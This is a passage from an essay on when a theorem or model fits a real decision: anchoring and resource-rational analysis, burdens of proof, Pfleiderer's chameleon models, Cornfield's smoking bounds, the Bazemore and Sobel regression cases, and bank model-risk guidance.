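That comes to 32 points with no adjustment, 22 with one, 20 with two and 22 with three. She should stop after two, 8 units short of the answer. Her estimate is biased towards the anchor, but removing the bias would add more points than it would save. If each unit of error adds 2 points instead of 1, she should make three adjustments and end up 4 units short. If each adjustment adds 12 points instead of 6, she should make one and end up 16 units short.

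In two experiments, Lieder and colleagues separately varied the penalties for taking time and for making errors. As the model predicts, people adjusted further from the anchor when the penalty for errors was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. This held whether they had thought of the anchor themselves or the experimenters had supplied it.

### Can a cost explain anything?

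An obvious objection is that a modeller can always find a cost that makes people's behaviour look optimal, and a single observation can indeed never refute the model. In the example, two adjustments are optimal if each costs between 4 and 8 points. If the woman had made only one, the modeller could have set the cost between 8 and 16, and if she had made three, between 2 and 4.

The modeller can answer this objection by keeping the cost of an adjustment fixed while something else changes. Suppose the woman makes between zero and five adjustments in each of two rounds, and errors cost twice as much in the second. If two adjustments were optimal in the first round, the cost of an adjustment is between 4 and 8, and any cost in that range makes three optimal in the second. Leaving aside exact ties, a model with one fixed cost allows only six of the 36 possible pairs of results, those in which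 she makes no adjustments in either round or one more in the second than in the first. But if the modeller lets the cost differ between rounds, perhaps because the woman was getting tired, all 36 fit and the objection succeeds.

So the objection is sound against a modeller who chooses her assumptions about the mind's limits after seeing the behaviour, but much weaker against one who has measured those limits separately, for instance by timing how long an adjustment takes. Lieder and Griffiths want the assumptions to rest on evidence of this kind. But in the last step of their method, the modeller revises her assumptions to remove a mismatch with the behaviour, so the objection applies again. She needs new data after each revision because the old data can no longer test the assumptions.

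Confirming the direction of an effect is also weak evidence, because many theories imply that people try harder when mistakes have worse consequences. Vanhasbroeck, Yu and Ariens, in *No need to be indirect*, illustrate the problem with four models of how long people take to answer a question. In the first, harder questions slow everybody's answers by a similar amount. In the second, people switch between fast guesses and careful thought. In the third, they gather evidence until they have enough, and in the fourth, they occasionally have very long lapses. All four can produce the same difference in average time between easy and hard questions, so a researcher needs the full distribution of times to tell them apart. Similarly, for anchoring, the size of the adjustments is a stricter test than the fact that they grew.

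### Good predictions and good advice

All these methods test how well a model predicts what people do, but a normative model can predict behavior badly and still be right about what people should do. If absent-minded drivers never toss coins, that doesn't count against the advice that they should. Similarly, prospect theory predicts valuations well, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to distort probabilities.

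Resource-rational analysis can also run into this problem, even though it derives what people do from what would be best for them. Suppose the modeller sees that the woman stopped after two adjustments and infers that each one takes effort equivalent to 4 to 8 points. He has assumed that she chose well, so he cannot then use that estimate as evidence that she did. An adviser may also be able to change her resources. If a calculator makes each adjustment almost effortless, she should keep going until the bias has nearly disappeared.

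The methods are more useful where a normative model predicts results as well as behavior. The less-is-more formula, for example, predicts test scores, so Lee could compare it with the scores of real students. Even then, completeness measures the average size of a model's errors, while the choice between A and B depends on *d*, the net effect of the omissions on A's advantage. Suppose A is really two points better than B. A model that overrates both options by five points still ranks them correctly, but one that overrates only B, by three points, wrongly ranks B first even though its average error is smaller.

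Researchers could estimate *d* by comparing the results of people who chose A with those of people who chose B, if the two groups were otherwise alike. But they could not use those results to learn about an option nobody had tried. For example, researchers studying absent-minded drivers would not discover the value of moving a key from one pocket to the other until a driver thought of doing it, no matter how many drivers they observed.

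## Who has to show that a model fits the case?

Researchers need data to show that a model has missed something, but people often have to make decisions before the data exist. Suppose an adviser recommends a policy based on a theorem, a critic objects that the theorem leaves something out, and neither can prove they are right. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof, because that person must support their claim or lose the point by default.

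Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, distinguish two duties that are both called a burden of proof. An attitudinal burden is a duty to have enough evidence for what you believe or do. A dialectical burden is a duty to present evidence to others in a discussion. They compare these to the rules on visas. A foreigner needs a visa to be in the United States but only sometimes has to show it, for example at an airport, and showing it does not end the need to have one. Similarly, presenting evidence can discharge a dialectical burden or shift it to someone else, but the attitudinal burden remains.

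In one of their examples, a man who has come to clean gutters finds his ladder too short and wonders whether to borrow a longer one. He needs good evidence that the borrowed ladder is safe before he climbs it, but he can stay on the ground without evidence that it is unsafe. The burden is uneven because a fall would be much worse than dirty gutters. For a driver who is late for an appointment and comes to an unexpected fork in the road, the same standard of evidence applies to going left and going right, because a wrong turn would be equally bad either way.

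If people only want to know the truth, attitudinal burdens are always even, because whatever makes a claim more probable makes its denial less probable by the same amount. Dialectical burdens can still be uneven, because people have limited time and should not spend it on pointless arguments. Rules about who must argue therefore help bounded agents, and Aijaz and colleagues offer some rough ones. A stranger who says that his name is Chris need not prove it, and anyone who doubts him should give a reason. Someone who announces cold fusion should support the claim before others spend time refuting it. When one side can produce the evidence much more easily, that side should do so, which is why tax authorities ask people to document their own incomes.

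So anyone who acts on a theorem needs evidence that it applies to their case, even if no one challenges them. The dispute is about how much of that evidence they must present, and what a critic has to say before they must present more.

### Evidence before advice

Rubinstein's *Modeling Bounded Rationality* ends with an exchange in which Simon complains that economists do not need more models at the moment: "we need evidence that will tell us which models are worth building and testing" (quoted in Daniel Friedman's 1998 review of the book). Shalizi, in another review, gives a reason why such evidence matters more for limited agents than for ideal ones. An ideal agent can only choose the best option, but limited agents can follow any of countless procedures, with different results, so a theorem about one procedure may be no guide to an agent that uses another.

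In *Chameleons* (2020), the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer makes a similar demand of anyone who uses a model to guide policy. In his view, a correct proof is enough to put a model on the bookshelf, but before using it, people should compare its assumptions with what they already know about the world and ask whether it omits anything important. Some people skip this check and present the model's conclusion as a fact about the world, then answer that it is only a model when somebody questions the assumptions. Pfleiderer calls models used this way chameleons, though he says the fault lies with the people who use them.

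This often happens when people shorten "Q shows that X follows from certain assumptions" to "Q shows that X". Anyone who objects to the assumptions is then told that all models are unrealistic, and that X deserves to be taken seriously until a test refutes it. *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) describes X as having become "innocent until proven guilty", in a passage that Foss considers the essence of the essay.

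Pfleiderer's main example is a 2012 paper by Harry DeAngelo and René Stulz, whose title states that high leverage (heavy reliance on borrowed money) is optimal for banks. Their model leaves out taxes, deposit insurance and conflicts of interest, and in its main version the bank's assets carry no risk. They acknowledged that they had ignored some important influences on real banks. But in 2013 *The Economist* argued against making banks hold more capital and cited the paper as showing that banks do better with high leverage. Pfleiderer compares this to using a model that counts only the pleasant buzz of alcohol, not liver disease or drunk driving, to prove that people should drink all day.

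He also argues that a proof is weak evidence about the world because a skilled theorist can usually find assumptions that lead to the desired conclusion. For instance, the absent-minded driver's best payoff was 1, 4/3 or 4, depending on what the theorist assumed he could carry.

Background knowledge can test a mechanism as well as a list of assumptions. Douglas Diamond and Raghuram Rajan modelled a bank manager who could threaten to stop collecting the bank's loans unless its funders paid him more. If depositors can withdraw their money at any time, first come, first served, such a threat would start a run on the bank, so he does not make it. People have cited this model to argue that short-term debt disciplines bank managers. But in 2012 JP Morgan lost $6.2 billion on bad trades and no run followed. Pfleiderer points out that its chief executive could therefore have demanded a bonus of that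 size without starting one. If he could have extracted less than that, because the shareholders would have replaced him, a run would have been even less likely. So fear of a run cannot be what restrains him. (Pfleiderer does not blame Diamond and Rajan, who called their paper a theory and did not claim that it described modern banks.)

This objection required only a known fact and some attention to its size, not a rival theory of banking or a statistical study. It also shows what we can reasonably expect a model's user to do. Pfleiderer does not ask for every assumption to be true. Paul Krugman put the test as "Is it realistic enough for what I'm trying to do?" in a comment quoted in *カメレオン*, on the Japanese blog himaginary (2014).

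### "It takes a model to beat a model"

Many economists think a critic has to do more than point out that a model leaves something out. Every model does, so if that were a good objection, it would defeat them all. Hanson has a similar motive for demanding that people who disagree give some reason to think they are the exception.

Rubinstein (2006), in *Dilemmas of an Economic Theorist*, gives some evidence for this view, although he draws other conclusions from it. Many economists have adopted hyperbolic discounting, a theory in which people mind a short delay much more when it is about to begin than when it is far off. It can explain why somebody would take one apple today over two tomorrow, yet prefer two apples in 21 days to one in 20. Rubinstein asked 354 people to choose between receiving $1,000 in eight months and receiving $500 in six months and another $500 in ten. The theory predicts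 that the great majority will choose the two payments, but 54% chose the single one. He expects that somebody can find an experiment that contradicts any reasonable set of assumptions. If he is right, dismissing every model that fails one experiment would mean dismissing them all.

Critics also rely on models. The economist Dani Rodrik, in Prospect's *Dani Rodrik when economics works and when it doesn't*, says that nobody can interpret evidence without a model, stated or unstated. Someone who argues against Hong and Page that mixed teams quarrel is using a model of how teams work, and it may be less accurate than theirs. INET's *What's wrong with economic models* adds that formal models often make it easier to see how strong an argument's assumptions are and how much its conclusion depends on them. A critic can therefore be expected to point to a particular assumption, which would be harder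 if the argument were in ordinary prose.

Munger (2022), in *It Takes a Model to Beat a Model*, traces the maxim in his title to George Stigler, who wrote in 1942 that people should use a theory that is right 51% of the time until a better one comes along. Munger finds that economists often repeat the maxim but rarely justify it. He describes how it works against economists of the Austrian school, who deny that anyone can usefully model a whole economy through totals such as employment and the price level. Munger compares such a model to mixing ten colours of paint and theorising about the grey that results. These critics cannot offer a better model of this kind because they think none can work. Munger considers them largely right but politically ineffective, because governments want advice and it is hard to argue that a bad model is worse than none when nobody can specify what would happen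 without one.

The maxim is reasonable advice for a researcher choosing the best available explanation, but it is less suitable for someone choosing an action, because a critic can sometimes show that an action is bad without a model of why. One of Rubinstein's own surveys is an example. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name an amount between $180 and $300. Both receive the lower amount, and if the amounts differ, the player who named the higher one pays the other $5. Each player does best by naming slightly less than the other, so at least one has a reason to change unless both name $180. Standard game theory therefore predicts $180. Rubinstein asked 2,985 people, mostly students and academics, what they would choose, and 55% named $300 while 13% named $180.

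Someone who names $180 against an opponent drawn at random from these people will receive about $184 on average, and someone who names $300 will receive over $260. Rubinstein knew of no model in game theory that explained the answers. A player who has seen the answers can reject the advice to name $180 without such a model.

Stigler's rule also doesn't account for how serious mistakes are. A theory that is right 51% of the time about whether a ladder is safe is slightly better than a coin toss, but nobody should rely on it to decide whether to climb one.

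### Waiting for the predictions

Milton Friedman's view, that a theory needs only to predict well, would make much of this argument unnecessary. Neither side would have to discuss the assumptions, and both could wait to see how well the theory predicted. Friedman wrote in 1953 that the assumptions of important theories are "wildly inaccurate descriptive representations of reality", a remark that Zaman (2020), in *Models and Reality*, blames for much that later went wrong in economics. Friedman argued that complete realism is impossible, so people need some way to tell whether a theory is realistic enough, and that the only way is to see whether it predicts well enough for the purpose.

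Pfleiderer answers with a theory that inflation in the United States depends on the average height of the men who won Oscars the year before. A few of the absurd theories someone could invent will fit the past very well, and some of those will keep predicting well for years. Suppose people try a million rules for predicting whether inflation will rise or fall each year, each no better than a coin toss. After ten years, about 977 will have been right every time, and after another five, about 30. A sensible rule that is right in four years out of five has only a 3.5% chance of a perfect record over the same 15 years. Anyone who judged the rules only by their predictions would prefer the absurd ones. In practice nobody would, because people know enough about prices and actors to think such a rule is almost certainly false.

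Others say that whether a model fits the case stays an open question until someone has done the decisive test. When people told Pfleiderer this about short-term debt and bank managers, he asked them to describe the test, and most of them rolled their eyes. To show what their position allows, he invented a theory about a bounded agent. In it, bank managers have limited attention and complicated debts use it up, so banks should borrow heavily and in complicated ways to keep their managers too busy to notice chances to cheat. The theory makes the testable prediction that banks' finances become more complicated as chances to cheat increase. Probably nobody will ever carry out a decisive test of it, so if the question stays open until then, everyone would have to keep taking the theory seriously.

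Hatcher and Minford (2023), in *Chameleon models in economics*, reply that economists should test such models rigorously wherever possible rather than reject them in advance. Minford and other macroeconomists have developed a method called indirect inference. A researcher runs a model many times to produce artificial histories of an economy, then fits the same simple statistical description to each artificial history and to the real one. She rejects the model if the description of the real history would be very unusual among the descriptions of the artificial ones. Le, Meenagh and colleagues, in *Testing Macro Models by Indirect Inference*, tried the method on widely used models and found that it tends to reject a substantially false model even with little data.

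Hatcher and Minford are right not to trust background knowledge too far. Before Goldstein's colleague gave German students his quiz, everyone in the group would have said that they knew German cities better than American ones and would score higher on them. Pfleiderer can accept this, since he compares background knowledge to a Bayesian prior, which enough evidence can overturn. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how to treat an untested model, which is the case that matters to someone who wants advice now. If there is no test she can wait for, background knowledge about the assumptions is the best evidence she has, and she would be foolish to ignore it.

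Friedman's famous example of someone acting *as if* he had solved a hard problem was an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he had calculated the angles with a physicist's formulas. Pfleiderer accepts the example but thinks it works for two special reasons. First, a player who practises for 10,000 hours at 100 shots an hour takes a million shots and immediately sees the result of each. Second, a physicist predicting the player's next shot knows everything that matters, including the size of the table and what the player is trying to do. Someone choosing a career or a pension gets very few attempts and may wait decades for the results. An adviser who assumes that such a person chooses as if he had solved the problem needs separate evidence that he does.

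### Stories and analogies

Rubinstein makes no claim about real cases, and so avoids having to show that his models fit them. He replied to Simon that models in economic theory should link the concepts people use in everyday thinking about economic situations. Sadrieh quotes Rubinstein's view that models should be judged by "the naturalness of the concepts" and by whether they lead to interesting conclusions. Rubinstein also pointed out that Simon's school had not tested all its own models. Daniel Friedman thought Simon had the stronger case, and Shalizi was "flabbergasted" that Rubinstein could build models so carefully and care so little whether their basic ideas were true.

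Rubinstein has kept to this view. In his 2006 essay he called models fables, and reported that when people asked him for help negotiating the price of a flat, he told them his work on bargaining theory was of no use for that. The August 2026 revision of his survey of bounded rationality still describes models as stories. He answers the complaint that models of limited agents are arbitrary by saying that every model makes very special assumptions, because weaker ones would lead to no conclusions.

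But a reader who acts on such a story is still claiming that it applies to a real decision. Rubinstein himself wrote in 2006 that a good fable leaves its readers with "some sound advice or a relevant argument" to use in the real world, and such advice needs the same support as any other.

Rubinstein also found that a formula can change what people recommend even when nobody has claimed that it covers everything. He asked students in Israel to imagine managing a pest-control company during a recession and deciding how many of its 196 workers to keep. In one version, a table showed that the company would make the most money, 2 million shekels a year, by keeping 100 workers, and 0.4 million by keeping them all. Among economics students at two universities, 49% and 45% chose to keep 100, compared with 16% of mathematics students and 13% of philosophy students. Some of the economics, business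 and mathematics students, selected at random, received a formula for the profits instead of the table, and around 75% of each group chose the most profitable number.

The formula gave almost the same profits as the table, and neither put a value on the workers' jobs. Students who saw the formula were apparently more likely to treat profit as the only thing that mattered. The students were answering a questionnaire, and real managers might behave differently. Still, the result suggests that a theorist cannot rely on readers to notice what a model leaves out, even when he has made no claim about it.

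In practice, Rubinstein sometimes provides the sort of evidence that Simon wanted. In one story in the revised survey, the director of a business school wants to admit only applicants with transitive preferences. He asks each applicant to compare three options, and announces rules that the answers must satisfy. Applicants whose true answers break a rule look for a lie that will get them in. The director can choose odd rules that let in all the transitive applicants, some of them by telling a white lie, and keep the others out. This works only because applicants start with their true answers and change them one at a time. Rubinstein adds that he and Jacob Glazer found experimental evidence that many people do start from the truth when they lie. He has therefore checked the assumption on which the result depends, though he doesn't claim that most people follow the whole procedure.

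Itzhak Gilboa, Andrew Postlewaite, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler propose a more practical role for such models in *Economic Models as Analogies* (2014). As Pfleiderer summarises them, a theoretical model is one more case that an economist can compare with a real problem. In George Akerlof's model of the used-car market, for example, sellers know which cars are bad and buyers do not, so buyers will pay only an average price and owners of good cars keep theirs. An official might expect the same in health insurance, because applicants know more about their health than insurers do. A critic could answer that the insurers require a medical examination, and the official would then have to explain why the comparison still holds.

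An analogy, like Shafer's between expected utility and gambling, supports a weaker conclusion than a theorem does, so it needs less evidence. But whoever draws the analogy still has to show that the two cases are alike in the ways that matter.

### When a missing feature is an objection

A critic who says only that a model leaves something out has not said which option the missing factor favours. Whether the criticism should change anyone's mind depends on how bad each mistake would be.

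Suppose the driver at the fork has a rule for finding her way that gives an 80% chance that her appointment is to the left. A passenger persuades her that there is a 5% chance that the rule has missed something and is worthless, in which case left and right are equally likely. The chance that the appointment is to the left falls to 78.5%, but she should still go left. An unspecified doubt like this makes her less confident but can't change her decision. Even if there were a 90% chance that the rule was worthless, the appointment would have a 53% chance of being to the left.

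The man with the ladder should take the same doubt more seriously. Suppose clean gutters are worth 1 to him and a fall is worth −100. From the ladder's age and his own weight, he calculates a 0.2% chance that it will break. Climbing is then worth about 0.8 on average, so he should climb. But suppose he also thinks there is a 5% chance that he has overlooked something, in which case the ladder would have a 20% chance of breaking. The chance of a fall rises to 1.19%, climbing is worth about −0.2, and he should stay on the ground. Because the calculated risk was already close to zero, an oversight could raise it a lot but could hardly lower it. In the notation used earlier, *d* is negative on average even though nobody has identified what he overlooked.

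But the 5% and the one in five need support too, because someone who applied them to every ladder would never climb one. A critic could support them by showing that similar calculations have often failed, or that nobody has checked one of the main assumptions. Where there are data, a low completeness score would also help. Any of these is a better objection than just saying that all models leave something out.

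An internet forum exchange about formal models of self-modifying agents (AI systems that rewrite their own programs) shows both kinds of objection. A critic guessed that there were perhaps 10 billion unrelated models of future AI, all about equally likely, so work on any one had only a tiny chance of being relevant. He asked the proponents to show that theirs was more likely than that. One of them replied that the same argument would prove that sixty years of AI research had achieved nothing, since every program is different, and that ideas developed for one design often carry over to others. This is a good answer to the guessed number, but it does not show that these particular ideas carry over. The critic had a fair reason to ask, because he was comparing the research with other uses of the same people's time. The discussion became more useful when he suggested a specific alternative, an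 AI made of many specialised parts like a human mind, and when somebody else objected that the models treated self-modification as separate from learning, although almost all learning is a form of it. The proponents could then have checked whether their results still held under either change.

A specific objection shifts the burden of argument back to the theorem's user if the critic has some reason to think that the missing feature is present and can say which option it favours. Naming a missing feature is not enough, because some, such as the colour of the warehouse in the model of the firm's stock, don't affect the decision. Aijaz and colleagues would add that once the user has given good evidence, the critic should explain why it needs another look. Otherwise a critic could prolong the discussion forever by naming one feature after another.

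It would be unfair to ask the critic to calculate *d* as well. Suppose she tells the firm that customers who find the shelf empty do not come back, and knows of two who went to a competitor. Like the taxpayer, the firm has the records. It also has the model, so it can find out much more easily than she can how often this happens and whether it would change the best level of stock. If the firm finds that nearly all such customers returned within a month, the critic has to come up with something new. If it refuses to look, it should not expect anyone to accept its advice.

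How much evidence the user needs depends on what she uses the theorem for. As Mayo-Wilson observed, a single odd model is enough to refute a rule that is supposed to hold in every possible case. A researcher who merely thinks an idea is worth exploring needs little evidence, and in her case Simon's demand for evidence before anyone builds a model seems too strict. Even Daniel Friedman, who took Simon's side, thought empirical work is more likely to succeed when researchers have a wide range of models to draw on. An employer who tries a mixed team on one short project needs less evidence than a university that changes its admissions policy for years. Cowen and Hanson, who use theorems about agreement to conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, need more evidence than someone who uses them to suggest that two people check their arithmetic.

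The consequences of doing nothing also matter. The man on the ground could wait for better evidence because dirty gutters do little harm. If he were on the roof of a burning house, he should climb down the same ladder at once, and anyone who wanted to stop him would have to show that the ladder was unsafe.

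## How do statisticians, courts and bank regulators assign the burden?

Statisticians, judges and bank supervisors regularly hear the objection that a model has left something out, and they have rules for who must answer it. Most of these models are statistical estimates rather than theorems, which affects how far the rules can guide someone applying a theorem.

### Showing that a rival explanation is tenable

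In 1960 the biostatistician Irwin Bross published an article on how to criticise statistical work. Gelman (2017), who found its advice surprisingly current, lists the faults Bross wanted critics to avoid: hit-and-run attacks, dogmatism, speculation and tunnel vision. Bross's main rule was that a critic who offers another explanation of the data must show that it is tenable, under the same ground rules as the person he criticises. A conceivable explanation is tenable only if it also fits the known facts.

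In the 1950s, statisticians disputed whether smoking causes lung cancer. Ronald Fisher, one of the founders of modern statistics, suggested that genetic differences between smokers and non-smokers might explain the link. An opponent objected that this could not explain why lung cancer had become more common. Fisher answered in *Smoking. The Cancer Controversy* (1959) that he had never expected it to, since the rise could have a different cause. His reply was fair, because a rival explanation has to account only for the result in dispute. But his genetic explanation did have to account for the very large difference in lung cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers.

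Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues worked out what that would take in *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959). The figures they had to explain, as Zwahlen reports them, were a risk of lung cancer about nine times as high for smokers as for non-smokers, and about 60 times as high for heavy smokers. Suppose that smoking is harmless and that a hidden factor X multiplies the risk of cancer by *R*. If a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers have X, the smokers' risk divided by the non-smokers' is

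[1 + *p*₁(*R* − 1)] / [1 + *p*₀(*R* − 1)].

However large *R* is, this ratio cannot exceed *p*₁/*p*₀, so X must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers have X, at least 90% of smokers must have it. If 12% of non-smokers have it, the figure for smokers would have to be 108%, so X cannot be the whole explanation. The ratio also cannot exceed *R*, so X must raise the risk of cancer at least ninefold. For heavy smokers, where the ratio is 60, X cannot be the whole explanation if more than one non-smoker in 60 has it. Cornfield and his colleagues wrote that "no such agent has been found or suggested". They wanted more research but thought the evidence was already sufficient for public health measures.

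A factor that only just met both conditions would still be too weak. If X were exactly nine times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by exactly nine, it would produce a ratio of at most 81/17, or about 4.8. In 2017 Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a measure that allows for this, the E-value. It is the strength that a hidden factor would need in both respects, if it were equally strong in both, to explain away an observed risk ratio *RR*:

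*E* = *RR* + √(*RR*(*RR* − 1)).

For a ratio of 9, *E* is about 17.5. Early studies found that smokers died of coronary thrombosis at most about twice as often as non-smokers, and for a ratio of 2, *E* is only 3.4. Something in smokers' lives strong enough to explain the smaller ratio is much easier to think of. The formula can't show whether such a factor exists, so the reader still needs to know something about heart disease.

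Cornfield was defending the claim that smoking causes cancer, yet he calculated what his critics had to find. Bross's rule is harder for critics to meet when nobody has done such a calculation, and hardest when nobody has collected data on the factor they suspect. They may then be unable to show that their explanation is tenable even if it is true. Under a strict standard, a statistician who criticises a cancer study must also know a good deal about cancer. Bross later proposed quasi-judicial hearings, which he called adversary science, to settle scientific disputes that affect public policy. He took part in a pilot at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the pilot ran into difficulties.

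### Missing variables in pay discrimination cases

American courts had to settle a similar question about multiple regression, a method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result such as salary. Employees who allege discrimination use it to compare people who are alike in everything relevant except race or sex. The employer can nearly always name a factor they left out.

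In *Bazemore v. Friday*, which reached the Supreme Court in 1986, black employees of North Carolina's Agricultural Extension Service claimed that it paid them less than white employees in the same positions. A regression that took account of job title, education and length of service put the gap at $331 a year in 1974 and $395 in 1975. The appeals court rejected this evidence, saying that a proper analysis should include "all measurable variables thought to have an effect on salary level". Justice Brennan, joined on this point by all the other justices, called that plainly incorrect. Leaving out variables will normally affect an analysis's "probativeness, not its admissibility", so a court should give an incomplete regression less weight but still consider it along with the other evidence. Brennan added in a footnote that some regressions may be so incomplete that they are irrelevant. The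 employees had to prove only that discrimination was more likely than not.

One missing factor was that some counties contributed less than others to salaries. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that these counties contributed $1,000 a year less per employee. If 70% of black employees and 30% of white employees worked there, this alone would make black employees' average pay $400 lower than white employees', enough to explain the whole gap in 1975. If the two groups were equally likely to work there, the lower contributions would explain none of the gap. The federal government, which had joined the case on the employees' side, presented evidence that black employees were not concentrated in the counties that contributed less.

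Another missing factor was job performance. When the Extension Service's own expert added performance rankings to his regression for 1975, the racial salary gap grew from $384 to $475. The second calculation lacked a fifth of the data and the expert could not explain the increase, so the result is weak evidence that the true gap was larger. But it did not support the claim that performance explained the gap. Brennan criticised the Service for declaring that many factors affect salary without trying to show that accounting for them would eliminate the gap.

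Judge Pratt (1988), in *Sobel v. Yeshiva University*, turned this criticism into a rule for the federal appeals court in New York. A defendant who challenges a regression for leaving out factors has to show that those factors would weaken the evidence of a disparity. Women doctors on the faculty of Yeshiva's medical school claimed it paid them less because of their sex. The university replied that their regression measured productivity badly. Its experts said it was a mathematical fact that imperfect measures of productivity exaggerate the effect of sex if women generally score lower on them. Pratt pointed out that poor measures would cause no such error if men and women were equally productive. Yeshiva therefore had to show that the error had actually occurred.

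Pratt also wanted a separate argument for each missing variable, ideally with a new regression that included it. Yeshiva had offered a single regression containing every factor it could think of, so the court could not tell which of them mattered. Pratt was equally strict with the trial judge, who had suggested that men earned more because they were more often their families' only earners. Nobody had presented evidence that this was true of the faculty or that the school had paid people on that basis.

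Academic rank was the only factor Yeshiva had shown to reduce the pay gap. The women objected that sex discrimination might have influenced promotions too. Suppose a university pays men and women of the same rank equally but promotes women later than equally good men. A regression will show the resulting pay gap only if it leaves out rank. Adding a feature can therefore make a model worse for a particular purpose, so a critic who names a missing feature has to defend including it.

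These rules still limit what plaintiffs can leave out of a regression. A 1989 decision quoted in the *Reference Guide on Multiple Regression* described the first step as specifying all the legitimate factors likely to have a significant effect. In 1996 the federal appeals court in Washington observed that courts had not read *Bazemore* to require them to accept regressions that omit clearly major variables. It cited the Second Circuit's *Sheehan v. Purolator, Inc.* (1988), where the regression omitted education and prior work experience.

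### What an expert's side must show first

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 governs whether an expert may testify. A December 2023 amendment made explicit that the party offering the expert must show the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets each of several requirements. The testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods, and the expert's opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case. This last requirement resembles an application claim. The committee that drafted the amendment explained that many courts had wrongly left such questions to the jury, as if they affected only the weight of the testimony.

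This is largely consistent with Brennan because the two rules mostly govern different stages. If an expert's regression ignores a major factor, she may be unable to show that she applied her method reliably, and the judge should then exclude the regression. If the judge admits it, the remaining objections affect only its weight, and Pratt's rule determines what the other side must do to make them count. Rule 702 applies to both sides, so an employer that answers with its own regression has to meet the same standard.

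### Checking a bank's model before anyone relies on it

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise American banks, did not wait for somebody to object before setting out how banks should check their models. Their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, warns that even a sound model can do harm if a bank uses it outside the conditions its developers intended it for.

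Regulators expected banks to validate each model before first using it, by examining its assumptions, variables and data. In general, the reviewers should neither have built the model nor use it, and should have no stake in the result. The regulators called the underlying principle "effective challenge" and said that it requires incentives, competence and influence. If a reviewer lacked influence, the bank might ignore a serious fault that the reviewer had found.

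If the reviewers found significant deficiencies, the bank was to stop using the model, or use it only under very tight constraints, until it had fixed them. If the bank had too few data to validate a model properly, it had to tell the model's users and senior managers, and reduce the risk in other ways. A lack of evidence therefore counted against relying on the model, whereas under Bross's rule it can count against the critic.

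The regulators told banks to keep testing a model while it was in use. Suppose a model predicts that a bank's trading losses will exceed $1 million on 1% of days. In a year of 250 trading days, that should happen two or three times. If it happens ten times, either the model is wrong or something very unlikely has happened. A correct model would do this badly in only about one year in 4,000, provided that losses on different days are independent. The bank should find out whether the model omits a material factor, whether it treats a recorded factor wrongly, or whether the result was chance. The regulators also told banks to record how often staff overrule a model. If the staff's decisions consistently turn out better than the model's, the model probably needs revision, even if nobody can yet say what is wrong with it.

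Regulators replaced these instructions on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with the OCC and a third regulator, keeps validation and effective challenge and is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Banks should generally validate a model before using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use it first if it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers suitable controls. The regulators no longer criticise a bank just for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of its models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it had the force of law.

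The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for these, which, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, creates no new requirements for banks. It suggests basing the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need closer supervision than an advanced one that helps staff draft internal documents.

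### Which rules suit a theorem

| | Who must speak first | What counts as a sufficient objection | When the burden shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bross | Whoever proposes an explanation of the data | A rival explanation that fits the known facts | Once a critic has shown that the rival is tenable |
| Brennan and Pratt | The employees, with a regression that covers the major factors | Evidence that a particular missing factor would reduce the disparity | The employer must answer the regression, but the employees must still prove discrimination |
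| Rule 702 | The party offering the expert | A good reason to doubt that the method fits the case | Once the judge has admitted the testimony |
| Federal Reserve and OCC, 2011 | The bank, before using the model | A significant deficiency found by a reviewer | Never, since the bank must keep testing |

Bross and Pratt ask the most of critics, but only after the other side has an empirical finding, such as a ninefold risk or a pay gap. Citing a theorem does not meet that condition. A university that relies on Hong and Page's proof, for example, does not yet have evidence that its own mixed classes perform better. Like a party offering an expert witness or a bank that has just bought a model, it should present evidence that the theorem fits its case before demanding that critics prove anything.

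Once it has done so, Pratt's rule is sensible to borrow, because the arithmetic behind it also applies outside the law. A missing county variable that affects black and white employees equally cannot explain a gap between them. Similarly, a missing feature that changes the value of two options equally cannot reverse their ranking, as the condition on *m* + *d* implies.

Pratt's preferred form of objection, a new regression, is harder to apply to theorems. Yeshiva and the women's experts could run different regressions on largely the same agreed data. A critic of a theorem can change one assumption and derive a different result, as Lederman did for Aumann's theorem. This shows that the result depends on the assumption, but the critic still needs separate evidence about whether the assumption holds in the case being decided.

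Cornfield's method works for a theorem only if whoever uses the theorem knows how large an advantage it predicts. The less-is-more formula gives critics such a figure, but Hong and Page's theorem does not.

Other parts of these rules depend on the institutions that enforce them. A court has to decide the case even if the evidence is evenly balanced, so one side must lose by default. It can also order an employer to disclose its pay records. Someone debating whether to adopt a hiring policy usually can't force the other side to disclose anything, but she may be able to postpone the decision or try the policy on a small scale. Banks can afford full-time reviewers, but few people who cite theorems could.

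Even a small organisation can use a reviewer with no stake in the result. The bank regulators warned in 2011 that people are less likely to challenge a model when its results favour them. An employer who already wants a mixed team is unlikely to look hard for faults in a theorem that supports choosing one. She should ask a colleague who doesn't mind how the team is chosen to check the theorem's assumptions, and agree beforehand to wait for the answer.
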